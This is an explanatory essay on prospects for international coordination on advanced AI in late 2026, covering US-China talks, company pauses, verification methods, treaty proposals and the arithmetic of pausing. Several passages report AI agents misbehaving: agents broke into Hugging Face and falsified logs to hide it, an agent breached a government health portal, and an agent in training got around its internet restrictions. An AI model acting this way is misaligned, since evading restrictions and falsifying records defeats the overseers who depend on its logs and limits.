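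Governments can also postpone decisions that would be hard to reverse. Forethought suggests adding a clause to new space laws that makes claims outside the solar system conditional on international agreement. Governments would give up little by accepting this clause today, because nobody can make such claims yet, but it might be impossible to negotiate later, when somebody is able to make them.

### Starting points that coordination can't rescue

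Coordination can't lead to a better world from every starting point. It can't help if humanity is already extinct or a catastrophe is too close to prevent. It also can't help if an AI system enforces a bad constitution that nobody can amend, even if everyone alive wants to change it and agrees on how.

The claim also fails if the people in power have made their own bad values permanent. They may be sincere and coordinate very well, but they will use that coordination to keep the world as it is. Well-meaning people with different values could improve such a world only by taking power from them, and those in power may have made that impossible.

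A weaker kind of lock-in allows the future to improve but prevents it from becoming near-best. If groups with incompatible values have divided up the universe and can all defend their shares, they may agree on many small improvements but never get close to what any of them considers best.

An ordinary dictatorship isn't hopeless in the same way, because the dictator can change his mind or die. But MacAskill argues that the point of no return could come before any of the technologies for permanent control exist, if a group that holds power for a few years can develop them in that time. People might therefore pass that point without noticing and go on negotiating as if the outcome were still open.

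## Where does the world start from with advanced AI?

At the end of 2026, nobody has used AI to take permanent control of a country, and no AI system has caused a global catastrophe. As far as anyone can tell, the outcome is still open. But there have been warnings. In July, nearly 700 agents (AI programs that carry out long tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The agents ran on models from the American company OpenAI and falsified logs to hide their activity, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. Australia later said an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal.

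How much coordination could achieve from here depends on how many actors have to take part, how much they trust each other, and whether they can check compliance. It also depends on whether they can make binding commitments and which mistakes they could undo.

### A small group with open edges

Few organisations can build the most advanced AI. Most of the leading ones are American or Chinese, so two governments could regulate nearly all of them. The chips they need come mainly from one Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, which depends on machines from one Dutch company, ASML. In this respect AI looks more like CFCs, which a handful of companies produced, than like carbon emissions.

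However, the group is hard to keep small. Chinese companies have been training models on advanced American chips in rented data centres in South-East Asia, as WPXI's *China pushes back after US warns of growing risks for American firms* explains. The countries that host those data centres therefore matter too. On 16 November the United States tightened its rules on such remote access, a move Beijing called "economic coercion".

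Chip restrictions also give China a reason to develop its own supply. US treasury secretary Scott Bessent said Chinese companies had ordered few H200s, the best Nvidia chips they can buy under licence, while they tried to build their own. He thinks they are "probably many years behind", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. If they catch up, nobody will be able to enforce an agreement by controlling a few foreign suppliers.

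### What the companies have offered

Calls to slow down became more prominent in 2026. The open letter "Pacing the Frontier" appeared in July. In September, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate the speed of its progress, and that governments cooperate globally. Anthropic committed to the first of these whatever its rivals did.

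According to Yeni Şafak's *Top AI leaders back Amodei's call to slow frontier development* (2026), OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed with Amodei and promised to match the offer on evaluators, and Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote that "Dario is right". Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry didn't need to slow down, although his company, Meta, had delayed a model over safety and security concerns, as ETV Bharat reported in *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026).

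Pausing work is a more credible signal than praising an essay, because the company gives something up. In August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in the training that prepares its latest models for release, and it delayed its largest planned run until the 28th, according to its post *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company stopped external cybersecurity evaluations and paused some higher-risk training for several weeks. OpenAI paused again in September, after an agent in training got around its internet restrictions and consulted an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

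These companies can evidently stop when they want to. But they stopped because their own systems or tests had gone wrong, and they decided for themselves when to resume. Stopping also protected their own business, as it does for an airline that grounds its planes after a crash. The pauses are therefore weak evidence that a company would stop when most of the benefit went to others.

In February, Anthropic dropped a promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and said it would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The reasoning is understandable, since a company that pauses alone may hand the lead to a less careful competitor. But if every company adopted Anthropic's rule, only the leader could ever pause, and in a close race nobody would.

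Companies could avoid this problem by each promising to pause if the others do, but each would have to believe that all the others would keep the promise. If one of five companies was 90% sure of each of the other four, and thought their decisions were independent, it would be only 66% sure that all four would keep it.

A government could make such promises binding, but the American government has so far preferred voluntary ones. On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord that provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Trump called it morally binding, but no court can enforce it. An auditor might still embarrass a company that breaks its word. However, in the studies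 that Hoffman and colleagues combined, transparency without penalties made no measurable difference among international treaties outside trade and finance.

Trump had said a few days earlier that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". In November, at a summit in Shenzhen, China, he opposed "any form of globalist regulation", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", his preferred term for AI.) He also said the technology had "some bad elements" and needed watching. He or a successor could change course, but for now the government best placed to enforce an agreement among the companies doesn't want to enforce one.

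### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The US and China held their first AI dialogue in September, as part of their regular trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). After President Xi visited Washington later that week, both governments announced that the dialogue would continue in or by November and that they would set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two official texts, which are nearly identical, though the American one uses "SI" throughout where the Chinese one uses "AI".

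An incident channel between the US and China could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. Researcher Christopher LaRoche, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, points out that if an AI agent from one country got into the other's infrastructure, it would be unclear how either government could show that it wasn't attacking.

A phone call alone wouldn't show much. Imagine that American officials find a Chinese agent in a power grid and think there is a 30% chance that Beijing sent it deliberately. Beijing calls to say it was an accident. An innocent government would certainly call, but a guilty one might do so 80% of the time, so the call reduces the officials' suspicion only to

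(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7) = 26%.

If Beijing also supplies technical records that an innocent government could always produce and a guilty one could fake only 10% of the time, the figure falls to about 3%. The channel therefore has to carry convincing evidence as well as phone calls. Even an honest government might struggle to provide that evidence, because AI agents can falsify their own logs, as they did in the attack on Hugging Face.

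Both governments also have a lot to do at home first. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each would need a system requiring its own companies to report serious incidents. They would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one tells the other. A Chinese commentary, 华尔街见闻's *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, lists similar tasks for the November talks, including deadlines for reporting and some consequence for failing to report. It also quotes California state senator Jerry McNerney, who suggests his state could start building trust while the federal government moves more slowly.

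After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in mid-November, Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved. No written statement from the talks contains this agreement. China's own account says that AI should stay under human control but mentions no specific limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. In 2024, President Biden and Xi agreed that humans must decide whether to use nuclear weapons. The new understanding is broader if Bessent described it accurately, but Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how it would work.

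The next round of the AI dialogue was due on 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場* from the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網. It isn't clear whether that meeting took place or achieved anything. The new chip restrictions had cooled relations by then. On 30 November the American government warned companies about the growing risks of doing business in China, and Beijing accused it of "malicious smearing". Trump and Xi still expected to meet again in Miami in December.

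Holding the AI talks alongside trade talks makes it easier to link the two issues, but it also lets a quarrel over tariffs or chips interrupt cooperation on safety. A hotline is most useful during a quarrel, so it shouldn't depend on the rest of the relationship going well.

The United States and China have little trust in each other. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, believes Trump is willing to approve the talks because he is confident that the United States is ahead. But Chan considers an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, says that China is close enough to think it can catch up, and that September's modest results may be near the limit of what the relationship allows. The United States wants to keep its lead, and China doesn't want an agreement that makes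 that lead permanent. The Soviet Union had a similar objection to the Baruch Plan.

### Could anyone check?

The understanding about military AI would be very hard to verify. A drone looks the same whether a person or a program chose its target, so inspectors would have to examine its control software, which armies guard closely. Someone could also remove the human approval step soon after the inspectors left.

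It isn't even clear whether compliance would require a commander to approve every strike or only the operation as a whole. Approving every strike may mean little in practice, because if a system proposes 200 targets an hour, an officer has 18 seconds for each. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, another American think tank, warns that commanders under pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations unless governments define which decisions humans must make.

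Large training runs are easier to monitor because they use thousands of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp, Marks and colleagues, 2025) concludes that states could eventually check compliance in six largely independent ways. One relies on security features built into the chips, two use monitoring devices attached to them, and three rely on people, for example by protecting whistleblowers. But many of the technologies don't exist yet or haven't been tested against a determined cheat.

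How often the six methods together miss a violation depends on whether they fail independently. If each method misses half of all violations, and they fail independently, all six miss the same violation 0.5<sup>6</sup>, or 1.6%, of the time. But if one flaw disables the three that depend on hardware, the chance rises to 0.5<sup>3</sup>, or 12.5%. A government planning a large violation would look for such a flaw.

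The monitoring devices might partly solve the problem that blocked inspection of Soviet nuclear sites. In principle, a device could confirm that a data centre was following the rules without revealing what else it was doing. But both sides would have to trust the device, and each would suspect one the other had built. They would probably have to design and test it together, which they could do before agreeing on any limits.

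New ideas are much harder to detect. A researcher doesn't need a huge data centre to find a more efficient way of training AI. If efficiency doubled every year, a training run just under a fixed limit on computing power would achieve as much after five years as one 32 times larger does today. Governments would then have to keep lowering the limit, restrict research as well, or accept that the agreement would gradually stop working.

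### Three proposed routes

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that believes superintelligent AI could wipe out humanity, proposed a treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). A coalition led by the United States and China would limit the scale of AI training and ban research that advances towards superintelligence or makes compliance harder to verify. It would also track AI chips and their use. Existing AI applications could continue.

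MIRI believes the plan would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today, but acknowledges that new methods could weaken it and that the political will doesn't exist yet. Delay therefore makes the treaty harder to enforce, even if it also makes governments more willing to sign out of fear.

A second proposal is for governments to build advanced AI together. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) suggests modeling the effort on Intelsat, the international satellite project. Besides its temporary terms, Intelsat had an unusual voting system. The United States began with about 61% of the votes, but important decisions needed 12.5 percentage points more than the largest member held. The United States could block any decision but needed some support from others to pass important ones. This gave smaller countries a reason to join while letting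 the leading country keep its veto.

An AI version would need an American government willing to share control of its most valuable technology. Starting with a few allies would be easier than starting with China, but an alliance that left China out might intensify the race between the two blocs. Other countries might also doubt that the United States would still respect the voting rules once the system was powerful enough to make its partners unnecessary, because AI could give one member more power over the rest than satellites ever did.

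In *How to Avoid Two AI Catastrophes*, a 2026 episode of the Future of Life Institute's podcast, Nora Ammann of the British government's research agency ARIA describes a more gradual route. The catastrophes are domination, in which one power takes control of everything, and chaos, in which competition gets out of hand. She hopes that if AI advances slowly enough, many powers can use it to write secure software, protect infrastructure and support negotiations. They would build cooperation step by step rather than wait for one large treaty.

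| Proposal | Who has to agree first | What else it needs first | If China or the US stays out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty halting superintelligence | The US and China | A way to monitor most large collections of chips | The treaty fails unless its members can stop the outsider |
| Joint project | The US and some allies | Security good enough to prevent theft | The race between blocs continues |
| Gradual multipolar path | No fixed group | Defences that improve as fast as attacks | It can continue until someone gains a decisive lead |

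The gradual path requires the least from governments at the start, so it best fits the present level of trust. But it depends more than the others on how quickly AI improves, which nobody controls. If one country made several years' worth of progress in a few months, other countries might not have time to respond. The treaty would prevent such a leap, but it needs much more trust and monitoring than exist now.

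These routes could complement each other. Better security, incident reporting and devices for checking chips would be useful for all three, so governments could develop them without first agreeing on a goal. Developing them doesn't commit a country to a treaty, but it will let the country negotiate one faster if an accident suddenly changes people's minds.

### Playing out the race

Nobody can observe how governments will behave as AI approaches superintelligence, so some researchers ask people to act it out. In the game *Intelligence Rising*, participants play the leaders of governments and AI companies, who decide what to develop and how to treat their rivals. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin, Fox and colleagues, 2024) describes what facilitators observed in 43 games over four years.

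Races repeatedly destabilised the simulated world, and the facilitators judged international cooperation to be crucial for avoiding catastrophe. Players often reached international agreements but struggled to make them robust. National and company interests conflicted, cybersecurity mattered greatly, and unexpected crises could dramatically change the course of a game.

The games are useful for finding problems that planners have overlooked. They are poor evidence of how likely each outcome is, because the designers decide how fast the technology advances and how dangerous it is. If the rules make racing lead to disaster, the games can't show that real racing would. The findings also rest largely on the facilitators' experience rather than on controlled comparisons like those in the minimum-effort experiments.

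Players also differ from real leaders. They may be more reckless, because they stop governing their country when the game ends. But they may also cooperate more readily than a real government would, because they can walk across a room to talk to a rival and have come to a workshop about the dangers of AI. It is hard to know which effect is larger. Researchers could learn more by running the same scenario many times and changing one rule, such as whether players can verify each other's compliance.

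### Would a pause improve the starting point?

People can end a pause in a day, but they can't always undo the release of a dangerous system. A company can shut down a model on its own computers, but if someone has published or stolen the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), there may be thousands of copies that nobody can recall. Handing important decisions to AI could be even harder to reverse. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in November that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI, and that it was hard to imagine humanity keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than people. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, responded by calling for an urgent pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence.

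This seems to favour waiting, since a decision is much safer if it can be undone. But a pause can also have lasting effects. Bessent argues that American companies need to keep their lead because it is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. If they paused and lost that lead, they might never regain it.

In *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023), AI researcher Nora Belrose argues that a pause could also slow safety research, because safety researchers learn from working with advanced models. Development might move to countries with fewer rules. And if chips and ideas kept improving in the meantime, AI could advance very suddenly once the pause ended.

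To illustrate the last danger, suppose the largest training runs normally grow fourfold each year. A two-year pause could then end with a run 16 times larger than the one before it, with no intermediate run to learn from. The larger run would have happened in two years anyway, so the pause removes a step without making the final system arrive earlier. Governments could restore the step by raising the limit gradually or by restricting chip production during the pause.

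Whether a pause helps also depends on who joins it. In one example, a group of careful developers has an 80% chance of building a very powerful system first, and a careless rival has a 20% chance. The risk of disaster is 20% if the careful group wins and 40% if the rival wins. The table is based on the assumption that a pause lets the careful group halve its risk to 10%, and that the rival can reduce its risk to 30% if it joins.

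| | Chance that the rival is first | Total risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| No pause | 20% | 24% |
| The careful group pauses alone and loses some of its lead | 40% | 22% |
| The careful group pauses alone and loses most of its lead | 60% | 28% |
| Both pause | 20% | 14% |

Pausing alone reduces the risk as long as the rival's chance of being first stays below about 47%. So two people who agree about how dangerous the technology is can reasonably disagree about pausing alone if one thinks the careful group has a long lead and the other thinks the race is close. Both should prefer the joint pause, provided neither side can cheat.

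Opponents can reply that a joint pause isn't available now, since the present agreements between Washington and Beijing fall far short of one. That is a better argument against pausing alone than against trying to make a joint pause possible. The figures also assume that the careful group uses the extra time well. If it waits two years without making its systems safer, its risk stays at 20%, and any lead it loses makes the world's position worse.
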